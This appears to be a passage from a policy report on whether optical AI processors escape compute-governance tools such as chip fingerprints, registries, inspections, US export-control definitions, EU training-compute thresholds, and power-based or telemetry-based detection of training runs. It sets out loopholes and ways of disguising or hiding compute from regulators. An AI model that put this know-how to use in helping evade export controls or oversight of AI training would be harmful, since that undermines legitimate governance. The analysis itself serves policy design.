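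The response is easy to predict if the challenge is only an input to a mesh with fixed settings. The owner can measure the weight matrix, as described earlier, and a cheap digital computer can then calculate the light wave at every output. Challenges that change the phase shifters are much harder to predict. Even so, someone who has calibrated an optical processor well has already measured many of its flaws in order to correct for them. The experiment by Arnal Martínez and colleagues compared one chip with another, not with a software model. They mention that machine learning can often predict the responses of electronic fingerprints from a limited set of examples. It is an open question whether optical fingerprints would be much harder to predict.

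Timing would not fix the remote version. Although light may cross the core in picoseconds, the electronics first have to set the phase shifters, and the laser has to step through its wavelengths. The rack-mounted processor that Meyer and colleagues built takes 62 milliseconds to reload its weights. If a cheat could reload them in almost no time with better electronics, the time saved could cover up to 6,200 kilometres of extra distance.

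It would be better to read the core's fingerprint locally, so that a regulator would not have to trust the owner's detectors. A security module sealed in with the core could check the fingerprint at irregular intervals and sign location replies only if the latest check had succeeded. The slow check would then be finished before the ping arrived, so it would not delay the reply. A valid reply would show that the key was within the circle and that the core had recently been next to it. Nobody has published such a design, and it would fail if the owner could get inside the enclosure and feed the module false readings.

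Quantum physics offers a way to read a fingerprint remotely without a trusted module. *Quantum-Secure Physical Unclonable Function enabled by Silicon Photonics Integrated Circuits* (Sarantoglou, Tzekas and colleagues, 2026) studies challenges made of single photons. Nobody can fully measure or copy an unknown photon, so an owner who intercepted the challenge could not reliably work out which response to send. The paper also assesses how often the scheme would accept a device that an adversary had made under similar conditions.

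The obstacle for chip governance is that a verifier would need equipment in the same city as the processor, and perhaps in the same building. Good optical fibre loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so only one photon in a hundred would get through 100 kilometres, and practically none would get through 1,000. Ordinary amplifiers can't make up for this loss, because they would disturb the photons.

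### Registers and inspectors

A fingerprint or serial number is useful only if somebody has recorded it. The chip registry IAPS describes would list each chip's identifier, purchasing company and intended location. Mobile phone networks already keep a similar registry and can refuse service to phones listed as stolen. CNAS (2025) proposes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, require notice of every export, re-export or sale of a controlled AI chip. A registry also makes location checks harder to cheat, because the Kaliningrad trick then works only for a smuggler who can get chips registered in a nearby city.

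Ansari rates chip registries as near-term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips as of 2023. The record-keeping would be the same for optical processors, but regulators would have to decide what to register. A serial number on the card or server would track the electronics. To track the part that does the computing, the manufacturer would have to mark the optical core and link its number to that of the security module beside it. Even a passive diffractive layer could carry an engraved number. An owner could polish off or copy the number, so the register should also hold a fingerprint.

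Manufacturers could make that fingerprint easier to read. *Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes putting patterns of tiny pillars in parts of a photonic chip that otherwise hold only filler. It reports that the size and spacing of the pillars determine which colours the pattern responds to most strongly, both in simulations and in fabricated samples. An inspector could shine light on the chip and compare the result with the register. The chip would not have to be running, and the reading would not depend on the owner's electronics.

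However, this method needs a clear view of the chip, which a tamper-proof enclosure is designed to prevent. A manufacturer could build a window into the enclosure, but that might weaken it. Alternatively, inspectors could read the core before the enclosure is closed and check only the seal afterwards.

Physical inspection depends least on how a processor computes, and Ansari considers it deployable now. An inspector can count the machines, read their serial numbers and check their seals whether the processors are electronic or optical. But recognising an optical processor might take some training, because data centres already use photonic chips to carry data between electronic ones, and these could look much like optical processors from the outside. An inspector might need design documents, a fingerprint or a working test to tell them apart.

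The main limits on inspections are staff and money. Avellar recommends on-site inspections only for high-risk exports, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. Accredited private auditors could take over some of the work. Video inspections would be cheaper, but an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. Inspections are currently rare. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that they "don't really happen".

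Avellar suggests using pings first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. That would suit optical processors with a key sealed in beside the core. Pings would not work for loose cores, passive layers and fully optical computers, so inspectors would have to visit regularly. These visits would be affordable while large optical processors are rare, but expensive if they became common, and an owner could still move a machine the day after an inspection.

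## Do the legal definitions cover an optical processor?

A government can require registration, inspections or location checks only for machines that the law defines. The most detailed legal definition of an AI accelerator is in US export controls. It refers to digital processing units and a particular kind of transistor, so it would probably cover some hybrid optical processors because of their electronics, but all-optical ones could fall outside it.

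### What the main entry covers

Entry 3A090 of the US control list deals with AI chips. As it stood on 12 August 2026 in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online version of the regulations, it applies to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach certain performance levels. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

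Here $M$ is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, and $b$ is the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. In the entry's example, a chip performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 300 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is $2 \times 300 \times 8 = 4{,}800$.

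The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Together they define a stricter class, 3A090.a, and a milder one, 3A090.b:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

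A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations where these chips need a licence, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. It also formally repeals a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the bureau never enforced. Its summary mentions no change to the TPP formula or to the words "digital processing units".

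The November rule also applies TPP to whole data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This control covers only chips and computers in 3A090 and some related entries. An exporter could therefore supply optical processors outside those entries to a data centre serving Chinese customers without such a licence, however fast the processors were.

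### How an optical core would score

Suppose an optical core has 256 channels and takes in 10 billion inputs per second. Each input needs $256^2 = 65{,}536$ multiply-accumulates, so the core performs about 655 trillion per second. At 8 bits, its TPP is about 10,500, more than twice the threshold. About 1,140 such cores would reach the new limit for data centres.

Today's programmable cores are far smaller. A 64-channel core like PACE's, at a billion inputs per second, would have a TPP of only 66. The three-layer, 256-channel chip that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues projected would have a TPP of about 158,000 at 8 bits, nearly 33 times the threshold, though it would hold fewer than 200,000 parameters at a time. TPP measures how fast a chip does arithmetic, which is a fair guide to what a GPU can do because GPUs have large memories, but a much poorer guide to what an optical core can do.

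The bit length is also unclear, because a light wave can have any strength. Somebody classifying the 256-channel core could use the resolution of the converters that set the weights, the resolution of the converters that write the inputs, or the precision of the answers:

| Basis for the bit length | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit converters for the weights | 16 | 21,000 |
| 8-bit converters for the inputs | 8 | 10,500 |
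| 4-bit converters for the inputs | 4 | 5,200 |
| Precision of the answers, with a 19% error | 2.4 | 3,100 |

The last row uses the average error that Meyer and colleagues measured for a single matrix multiplication, converted very roughly to bits as $\log_2(1/0.19)$. It is the only row below 4,800 and also the hardest to defend, because the entry refers to the inputs of the multiplication, not the quality of the result.

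BIS has already settled a similar question for analog-to-digital converters. A note in entry 3A001 defines a converter's resolution as the number of bits it outputs, not its effective number of bits, which accounts for noise. The note doesn't apply to AI chips, but BIS could easily adopt the same convention for optical cores. Industry practice is similar. IBM Research describes an analog chip that computes inside its memory, and quotes its speed for matrix multiplications with 8-bit inputs and outputs.

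It is harder to assign a bit length to an all-optical processor. Only the first layer receives its inputs from a converter, and every later layer receives light that has no bit length. The converters that set the weights would still have a bit length, but there would be no such converters if the weights were fixed in a patterned surface.

The method of counting operations could affect the TPP even more than the choice of bit length. LightGen's reported 35,700 trillion operations per second would give a TPP of about 286,000 at 8 bits. But if that count overstated LightGen's useful work by a factor of 50 to 100, as Ma and colleagues found for another optical image generator, the TPP would be between about 2,900 and 5,700, which could be on either side of the threshold.

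The entry deals with disputed speeds by assuming the highest rate the manufacturer claims in documents such as a brochure. An optical start-up that advertises a very high speed to impress investors therefore also raises its chip's TPP, and may count operations more conservatively once it wants to export.

### Whether an analog core is digital

These calculations matter only if an optical core is a "digital processing unit". In ordinary engineering usage, a mesh of interferometers isn't one. IBM Research describes its chip as combining analog in-memory computing with several "digital processing units", a term it doesn't use for the analog part. Other entries on the control list also distinguish analog computers from digital ones. The maker of a photonic die that contains no logic would therefore have a good argument that 3A090 doesn't cover the die.

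BIS could reply that a note to the entry gives in-memory processors, neural processors and co-processors as examples of the chips it covers, and that some in-memory processors, including IBM's, are analog. The same note refers to a list of integrated circuit types that includes optical ones. This supports the view that a photonic die can be an integrated circuit, but the circuit must still have a digital processing unit. For a hybrid processor, BIS could add that the core and its converters together do the job of a digital unit, because they take in and return digital numbers.

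A hybrid processor might also qualify because of its electronics. An integrated circuit needs only one digital processing unit to fall under the entry, and the TPP formula adds up "all processing units on the integrated circuit". If the control logic in a package counts as a digital unit, the optical cores beside it could count towards the total even though they are analog. Putting them on separate dies would not prevent this, because the list of integrated circuits includes multichip ones. On this reading, a fast enough successor to PACE or Envise would need a licence as a complete package, but the same optical core sold alone might not. A company could exploit this by shipping the core and the electronics separately, although joining them abroad would be difficult for the same reasons that PACE's control chip was hard to replace.

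A fully optical computer could be easier to classify, because a digital processor doesn't have to be electronic. A much faster version of Kissner and colleagues' 2-bit processor would fit the wording of 3A090 better than an analog all-optical processor.

The answer matters a lot for exports to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. One condition is that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out in January. A new optical processor could not meet that condition, so if 3A090 covered it, an application to send it to China would still face a presumption of denial. If 3A090 didn't cover it, the exporter might not have to apply, unless another entry on the list covered it.

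### Chip area and transistor counts

Performance density matters only for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, since faster chips are already in the stricter class. It is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface and are used in more advanced manufacturing processes. A purely photonic die has no transistors, so its counted area is zero and its performance density is undefined. The entry has no rule for that case.

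A smaller core with 128 channels, at the same speed and 8 bits, has a TPP of about 2,620. Sold alone, it has no defined density. If the maker packages it with a 100-square-millimetre control chip that uses non-planar transistors, the density is 26.2, more than four times the stricter class's threshold. If the control chip uses older, flat transistors, the counted area is zero again, so the density is undefined. The same optical core could therefore need a licence with one control chip and perhaps not with another, even though it would do the same arithmetic.

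The rules for chip factories also depend on transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) created a presumption about logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors. A factory or packaging company that wants to export such a chip has to presume that it belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. As the code stood in August 2026, there were two main ways to overcome the presumption:

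- A chip designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests to the chip's TPP and performance density.
- The factory, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

The November rule removes some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to oversee companies that might have advanced chips made in third countries. The first option will also soon narrow for all designers. An April rule (BIS, 2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, and those who apply in time can count as authorised for 180 days while they wait.

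A photonic die would not trigger the presumption, because making it doesn't require an advanced transistor process. A hybrid package like Envise could, because its control logic uses a 12-nanometre process. Envise also has 50 billion transistors, too many for a factory to clear a similar package by transistor count. The designer would have to decide how to count the optical cores, then attest to the package's TPP. An all-optical inference processor might avoid this procedure, since many of its electronic parts could be made with an older process.

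### Older entries that name optical devices

The control list already has an entry for optical computers, 4A004, which defines them as computers "designed or modified to use light to represent data", with logic elements "based on directly coupled optical devices". The entry has no performance threshold, so it could apply to a machine with very little computing power. Exporters need a licence, on national-security grounds, to ship these computers to many destinations, including China.

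How well this definition fits depends on the machine. Kissner and colleagues' design for a fully optical computer matches it closely. An all-optical inference processor fits the parts about light and direct coupling, but its maker could argue that an interferometer doing analog multiplication is not a logic element. In a hybrid processor, electronics sit between the optical stages, so "directly coupled" describes the machine as a whole poorly. Entry 4A004 would therefore be most useful for all-optical and fully optical machines, where the transistor-based rules are weakest.

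The same entry covers "neural computers", whose hardware can change the weights and number of connections between their parts based on earlier data. A programmable mesh that adjusted its own weights during training might qualify. A mesh that only loads weights from elsewhere is a weaker case, and a layer with fixed weights could not qualify.

A licence under 4A004 is not a full substitute for one under 3A090. An optical computer in the ordinary part of 4A004 falls under the new data-centre control only if it also meets the performance levels for AI computers in entry 4A090. That entry covers computers containing a chip that "meets or exceeds the limits in 3A090.a", and a note to it includes analog computers. If "limits" means only the performance figures, an analog optical computer with a TPP of 4,800 would be covered. But the note doesn't prove that BIS meant to include analog chips, because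 an analog computer can also contain an ordinary digital accelerator.

The optical computers entry has a paragraph for machines that reach these performance levels. This is weak evidence that BIS thought an optical computer might reach them, because it added similar paragraphs to nine entries at once (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

Another old provision, in 3A001, covers optical integrated circuits for signal processing, but only if they contain a laser diode, a light detector and waveguides. It would be easy to design around. Neither the MIT chip nor the Xidian design appears to combine all three parts on one chip. The MIT chip receives its light through a fibre, so a chip built the same way would lack the laser. The Xidian design puts its lasers on a separate chip from the mesh and does its nonlinear step without a photodiode.

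The control on fast converters may be the most practical of the older controls. Entry 3A001 covers 8-bit analog-to-digital converters that take more than 1.3 billion samples per second, and the limit is lower at higher resolutions. A converter that read the 256-channel core's outputs at 10 billion samples per second would run at more than seven times the 8-bit limit. Even Meyer and colleagues' rack-mounted processor reads its outputs at 2 billion samples per second, which is over the limit at any resolution of 8 bits or more.

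This entry also has gaps. It doesn't cover analog-to-digital converters below 8 bits or digital-to-analog converters below 10 bits, and an optical processor can work with both. A company could also stay outside the entry by using several slower converters on separate channels, because BIS adds their speeds together only if they can work as one interleaved converter. Licensing converters would still make large, fast optical processors harder to build from generic parts. It would work for both all-optical inference processors and hybrids, since both have to turn their results into numbers.

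### Rewriting the definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fix most of these problems by changing the text, and it has changed the definition of an AI chip before. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) introduced the original controls. A year later, after receiving 43 public comments and consulting its technical advisory committees at length, BIS replaced four paragraphs of 3A090 with simpler ones, partly to make the calculations easier. The new text took effect in November 2023.

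BIS can also act much faster once it has decided what a rule should say. It filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later, with comments open until 19 January 2027. The entry for quantum computers shows that its staff can write controls for unusual hardware. One note explains that a photonic quantum computer may contain no permanent qubits, because it creates qubits while it runs and then discards them.

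The simplest amendment would be to delete the word "digital" from 3A090, but this would cover far too much. An ordinary lens performs a Fourier transform, in which every point of the incoming light affects every point of the outgoing pattern. If BIS counted operations as Chen and colleagues did for LightGen, a lens that received 1,000 million-pixel images per second would perform

$$(10^6)^2 \times 1{,}000 = 10^{15}$$

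multiply-accumulates per second. That is a TPP of 16,000 at 8 bits, more than three times the threshold, for an object that might come from a camera.

BIS could avoid this by covering only devices that a company designs or markets for AI computing. The entry already uses a similar test for slower chips, which need a licence only if they are for data centres. Covering only devices with adjustable weights would also exclude lenses, but it would exclude AI models built into patterned surfaces too. Built-in licences and meters could control those devices least.

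Performance density needs a different fix. BIS could count the area of photonic dies, but optical components are large, so this would lower the density of every optical processor. The 128-channel core would take up about 1,250 square millimetres at the Xidian mesh's 0.076 square millimetres per weight, giving it a density of about 2.1 and putting it in the milder class. A separate TPP threshold for optical chips would be simpler, and BIS could base it on how long the chips take to do a standard AI task instead of on a count of multiplications.

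An amendment would still have to take effect before buyers could stockpile optical cores. BIS defended the quick start of the 2022 controls partly by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Discussing a new definition for a year before adopting it could give buyers the same opportunity. For now there is little to stockpile, so BIS has time to write the definition first. A US definition would not stop a Chinese company that could make the processors without US technology, so its value also depends on who controls manufacturing.

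### The Chip Security Act

The methods allowed by the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks or other safeguards against smuggling, are less tied to electronic chips than the definitions in 3A090 are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, in which a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The examples include periodic audits where the chips are supposed to be. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and pings. The bill would require only one method, which the Commerce Department would choose.

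The department would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement on exported chips. It could demand only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. For an optical core without a key, the requirement would probably mean audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move machines before the inspectors arrived.

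The Act applies to a "covered integrated circuit product". If Congress ties that term to entry 3A090, an optical processor outside the entry would also escape the tracking requirement. Congress could prevent this by letting the Commerce Department add other AI processors to the list, or by naming optical processors in the Act.

*Chip Security* (Huizenga, 2026), an amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June, takes a more cautious first step. It would have the department first assess which mechanisms could reliably show that somebody had illegally diverted or accessed a chip, and develop incentives for industry to adopt them. That assessment would be a good opportunity to examine optical processors before technical requirements are set.

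The bill has supporters in both parties. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said of the tracking measures, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is stronger for optical processors than for GPUs, because location checks have at least worked in a demonstration on one GPU, the H100.

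Supporters want to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. Sources said in July that the main package of amendments to the Senate's version would include it, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The package would also contain the AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip sales, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. A letter described by American Compass asks Congress to keep all three in the final bill. When Rehman wrote on 18 November, negotiations over the defence bill were still under way, and observers expected the final text in December.

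## Could anyone still measure what the hardware is used for?

A regulator can know where a processor is, and that the law covers it, without knowing whether its owner is training a large model or answering customers' questions. Several methods are meant to detect the difference without a trusted meter in the chip, using the design of the model, the building's power supply, a cloud company's routine data, the records of a training run, or the links between chips. Most would remain usable after a shift to optical processors. The shift would do the most damage to methods that estimate the number of operations from energy use, and to methods that require a repeated calculation to give the same answer.

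### What counts as an operation

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which are the rounded numbers computers use to represent fractions and very large values.

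The strength of a light wave isn't a floating-point number, so the definition, read literally, covers arithmetic in the surrounding electronics but not the multiplications that light performs. A US order that applied until January 2025 was slightly wider. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that the order also covered integer operations, but those aren't analog arithmetic either.

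A developer would gain less from this loophole than it seems. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, regardless of the computing count.

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the hardware:

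$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ each chip's peak operations per second, and $U$ the average share of that peak in use. The second starts from the model. For large language models of the usual kind, with $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens (pieces of text) of training data, it is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or about 1/130 of the threshold. The formula doesn't depend on the chip, so it gives the same answer for a hybrid optical processor as for a GPU.

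The standard formula, $6PD$, could be wrong if optical processors needed a different training method. The 6 stands for two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass. The method that trained the MIT chip nudges all the parameters and compares the errors. It makes two forward passes and no backward pass, so it takes about $4PD$. The standard formula would be too high by a third of the reported figure, slightly more than the 30% margin that the Commission allows. The error is easy to correct once somebody knows which method the developer used.

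Operations are harder to count when light crosses a fixed medium. Suppose a developer puts a fixed diffractive layer, with a million input pixels and a million output pixels, in front of a small digital network and trains only the network. If every path from an input pixel to an output pixel counts, the layer performs $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations per image. At a million images per second, it would pass $10^{25}$ operations in 58 days, although the layer itself was never trained. If only trained parameters count, the layer adds nothing to the total, which is also wrong because it may do useful processing for the network.

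A better count would be the number of operations in a digital network that did the layer's job equally well, as in Ma and colleagues' test. If that cut the total by a factor of 50 to 100, as it did for the image generator they examined, the 58 days would become 8 to 16 years. The Commission's guidelines don't specify which count a developer should use for a fixed optical layer.

Precision causes less trouble, because the guidelines count every operation equally, whereas TPP multiplies by the bit length. But precision still affects $H$ in the hardware formula. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and an optical core has no official format. If a core averages four readings of each result to reduce noise, the hardware formula also counts four times as many operations as the model formula. A developer could argue that the repeats shouldn't count,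 since the guidelines already exclude recomputation done to save memory.

Researchers have had a similar argument about neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by passing brief spikes between artificial neurons. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that thresholds based on operations don't fit these chips, because they compute only when a spike arrives. Their main example is IBM's NorthPole, which ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 cards. It produced 28,356 tokens per second from 672 watts, or about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an H100. (The H100 was handling one sequence at a time and NorthPole 28, which makes the gap look bigger than it would be on equal terms.)

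The NorthPole example doesn't really support the argument. NorthPole ran an ordinary transformer in 4-bit numbers, and at two operations per parameter per token it did about 170 trillion operations per second. Anyone who knew the model could work that out. The objection is stronger for networks in which the number of spikes depends on the input, because the model's design then gives only an upper limit on the operations. Optical meshes are closer to NorthPole, since every input passes through every weight. Even the Xidian system, whose lasers fire in spikes, sends each input through all 256 weights first.

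Kashif and colleagues suggest that regulators require chips to report the energy they use for each output on a standard benchmark. That would be useful to know, but energy use would be a poor basis for limiting training, because a machine a hundred times more efficient could do a hundred times as much work under the same energy cap.

Their other suggestion, to log how many of a chip's weights change over time, suits optical processors better. Electronics have to write every adjustable weight in an optical core, so they could also count the changes. The count would be zero for a core that holds one finished model and high for a core in training. A small core running a large model would also produce a high count, because it has to reload weights constantly. To distinguish this from training, the electronics could compare hashes to check whether the same weights kept recurring.

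Optical processors therefore make the hardware count less reliable but mostly don't affect the model count. Better algorithms and changes in training practice already cause more problems for thresholds than optics does. When a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a "parent" model, the guidelines exclude the computing used to train the parent. Ansari lists this kind of reuse among the known loopholes, along with moving computation from training to use. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Article 51 already requires the Commission to adjust the threshold, when necessary, for better algorithms or more efficient hardware, so the Commission has the power to adjust it for optical processors too.

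### Power and heat

A data centre's electricity use is hard to hide, and optical processors would reduce it by less than their efficiency figures suggest. If matrix arithmetic takes a share $s$ of a facility's energy and optics makes that part $k$ times more efficient, the facility's new energy use as a fraction of the old is

$$\frac{E_{new}}{E_{old}} = (1-s) + \frac{s}{k}$$

With $s = 60\%$ and $k = 100$, this gives 0.4 + 0.006, or about 41%. Even an optical core that used no energy at all would leave 40%, because memory, networks, power supplies and cooling would still need theirs. The 60% is an assumption. It matters much more than the hundredfold gain does:

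| Assumed share of matrix arithmetic | Energy use after a hundredfold gain | Computation per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 1.4 times as much |
| 60% | 41% | 2.5 times as much |
| 80% | 21% | 4.8 times as much |
| 95% | 6% | 17 times as much |

Cooling would probably use less power too, since there would be less heat to remove. If cooling made up 10 of the 40 percentage points and fell in proportion to the rest, total use would be about 34% instead of 41%.

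A site that drew 100 megawatts would still draw 34 to 41 megawatts for the same work, enough for a utility company to notice. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, so infrared imaging, which Ansari mentions as a way to find undeclared data centres, would still have heat to detect. The owner might also fill the building with more machines, in which case total power use might not fall.

The last column of the table shows the bigger problem. An inspector who estimated operations from electricity use, assuming a GPU's efficiency, would underestimate the computing by a factor of 2.5 in the 60% case and 17 in the most extreme case.

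This conversion is unreliable even for GPUs. Kimpson and colleagues write the power that a meter reads as

$$P = rF + P_0$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ the energy per operation, and $P_0$ everything else, such as cooling and idle power. The meter gives only $P$, and the same reading can come from many operations at a low $r$ or few at a high one. The team measured how much $r$ and $P_0$ can vary on A100s, then calculated the most undeclared work that a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 1.16 times what the machine could do in the whole period at its declared precision. (It can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster number format.) This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule that the team constructed still hid at least 0.41. When the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions, and had some further restrictions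 to rely on, the bound fell to 0.059.

Nobody has repeated the experiment on an optical processor, but the equation suggests that the same amount of unexplained energy could hide much more work. If a meter reading leaves one kilowatt-hour unexplained, an A100 could have used it for about $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations at 1.3 picojoules each. A processor using a hundredth of the energy per operation could have done about $2.8 \times 10^{20}$. The machine's speed would then limit hidden work far more than energy would.

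Many optical cores would also shift power from $rF$ to $P_0$, because their lasers and heaters draw roughly the same current whether or not any data are passing through. A meter could show how long such a machine was switched on. Multiplying that time by the machine's peak speed gives an upper limit on the work it did, but the meter probably couldn't show much more than that.

Power readings can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. When many GPUs train a large model, their power use rises and falls roughly once per second, because they draw a lot of power while calculating together and less while exchanging results. Serving a model to customers has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down.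 It detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate, and needed only a meter that takes two readings per second. Against the best disguise the team tried, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a day.

These numbers are promising, but all the power data came from simulations. The detector also reacts to any other load with a similar rhythm. Ansari wrote in April that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training by its power use. There are now some figures, but none from a real data centre.

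Training on hybrid optical processors would make the rhythm in power use faster and weaker. In the simulations, the calculating phase takes 55% to 80% of each cycle. If optics made that phase almost instantaneous, cycles would come about two to five times as often, and the verifier would need a faster meter. One accelerator's power falls by about 255 watts between phases in the simulations. If all of that drop came from arithmetic and optics cut it a hundredfold, the swing would be about 2.6 watts, less than the 4 watts of noise that Kimpson and colleagues assume for the meter. A detector might still find the swing by measuring for longer, but it would have lost most of its margin.

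Optics would therefore leave large buildings as easy to detect as they are now, but it would make training harder to detect and make it nearly impossible to estimate operations from energy use. Distributed training and better algorithms would disrupt that estimate less, since neither changes the energy per operation a hundredfold. The method that detects training by its rhythms has a more immediate weakness, because it looks for chips that work in step and developers already have ways to train with much looser coordination.

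### Classifying work from routine data

Cloud companies already collect a lot of information about their customers' jobs for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose using it to tell large training runs from other work. They cite a classifier that was 95% accurate, but its task was easier than catching a developer who is trying to hide a training run.

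The data came from a computing cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the cluster's operators ran ten well-known neural networks, labelled each job by hand, and recorded measurements such as processor use, memory use and temperature. The classifier had to tell these ten types of AI job apart. Nobody was trying to disguise a job. Heim and colleagues also point out that such studies use few hardware set-ups and unusually standardised software.

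They also warn that an error rate of 5% may be too high. If a cloud company checked 10,000 jobs, 10 of which were forbidden training runs, a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would flag about 500 permitted jobs and 9 or 10 forbidden ones.

More recent studies have tested disguised work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that GPUs report about themselves. Of its 93 training workloads, 59 were disguised as something else. The classifier reached 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguises. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 GPU, which took 10 million readings per second. Its classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its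 training data. After training on other disguises, it detected at least 99% of training runs with three of the four disguises tested.

An optical processor would still give off many of the signals that these classifiers use. What follows is inferred from how the machines work:

| Signal | With an optical core |
|---|---|
| Billing records: type of machine, number, hours | Unchanged |
| Traffic between servers | Unchanged if electronics still send it |
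| Traffic to memory | Similar in a hybrid; mostly inputs, outputs and new weights in an all-optical inference processor |
| Power draw | Weaker, because lasers and heaters run steadily |
| Use of the arithmetic units | No counter in the core, but the converters' activity is a fair substitute |
| Chip temperature | Little information, because a cooler holds it steady; the cooler's own power may show more |

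Ansari mentions that the share of multiply-accumulates among a chip's instructions helps to identify AI work. That signal would disappear with an optical core, which doesn't execute instructions. The loss may not matter much, because a processor built only to multiply matrices is probably doing AI work anyway. Telling training from inference would be harder, and frequent changes to the weights might be the best clue.

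Existing classifiers would need new examples before they worked on optical machines. Heim and colleagues suggest that each cloud company list the few set-ups it sells that could train a leading model, run known jobs on them, and build its classifier from the results. The company would also check customers' identities, collect their declarations, and look more closely at doubtful cases. This would all work for a new kind of processor if the company did it before renting the machines out.

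Optical processors would thus make workloads harder to classify for a while, but not impossible. Deliberately disguising workloads is already a bigger problem, and so is splitting a training run among several cloud companies, each of which sees only part of it. The scheme doesn't cover machines that a developer owns and runs itself.

### Re-running part of the training

A stronger check is to ask a developer for a record of the training and repeat some of it. Ansari traces the idea to Jia and colleagues, who called it proof-of-learning, and describes how Shavit adapted it for regulation. The two versions together work roughly like this:

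1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and notes which data it used in between.
2. Firmware on the chip computes a hash of each snapshot and stores it or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer cannot then rewrite the history without changing the hashes.
3. Inspectors collect the records from a sample of chips and choose some stretches of the training to check.
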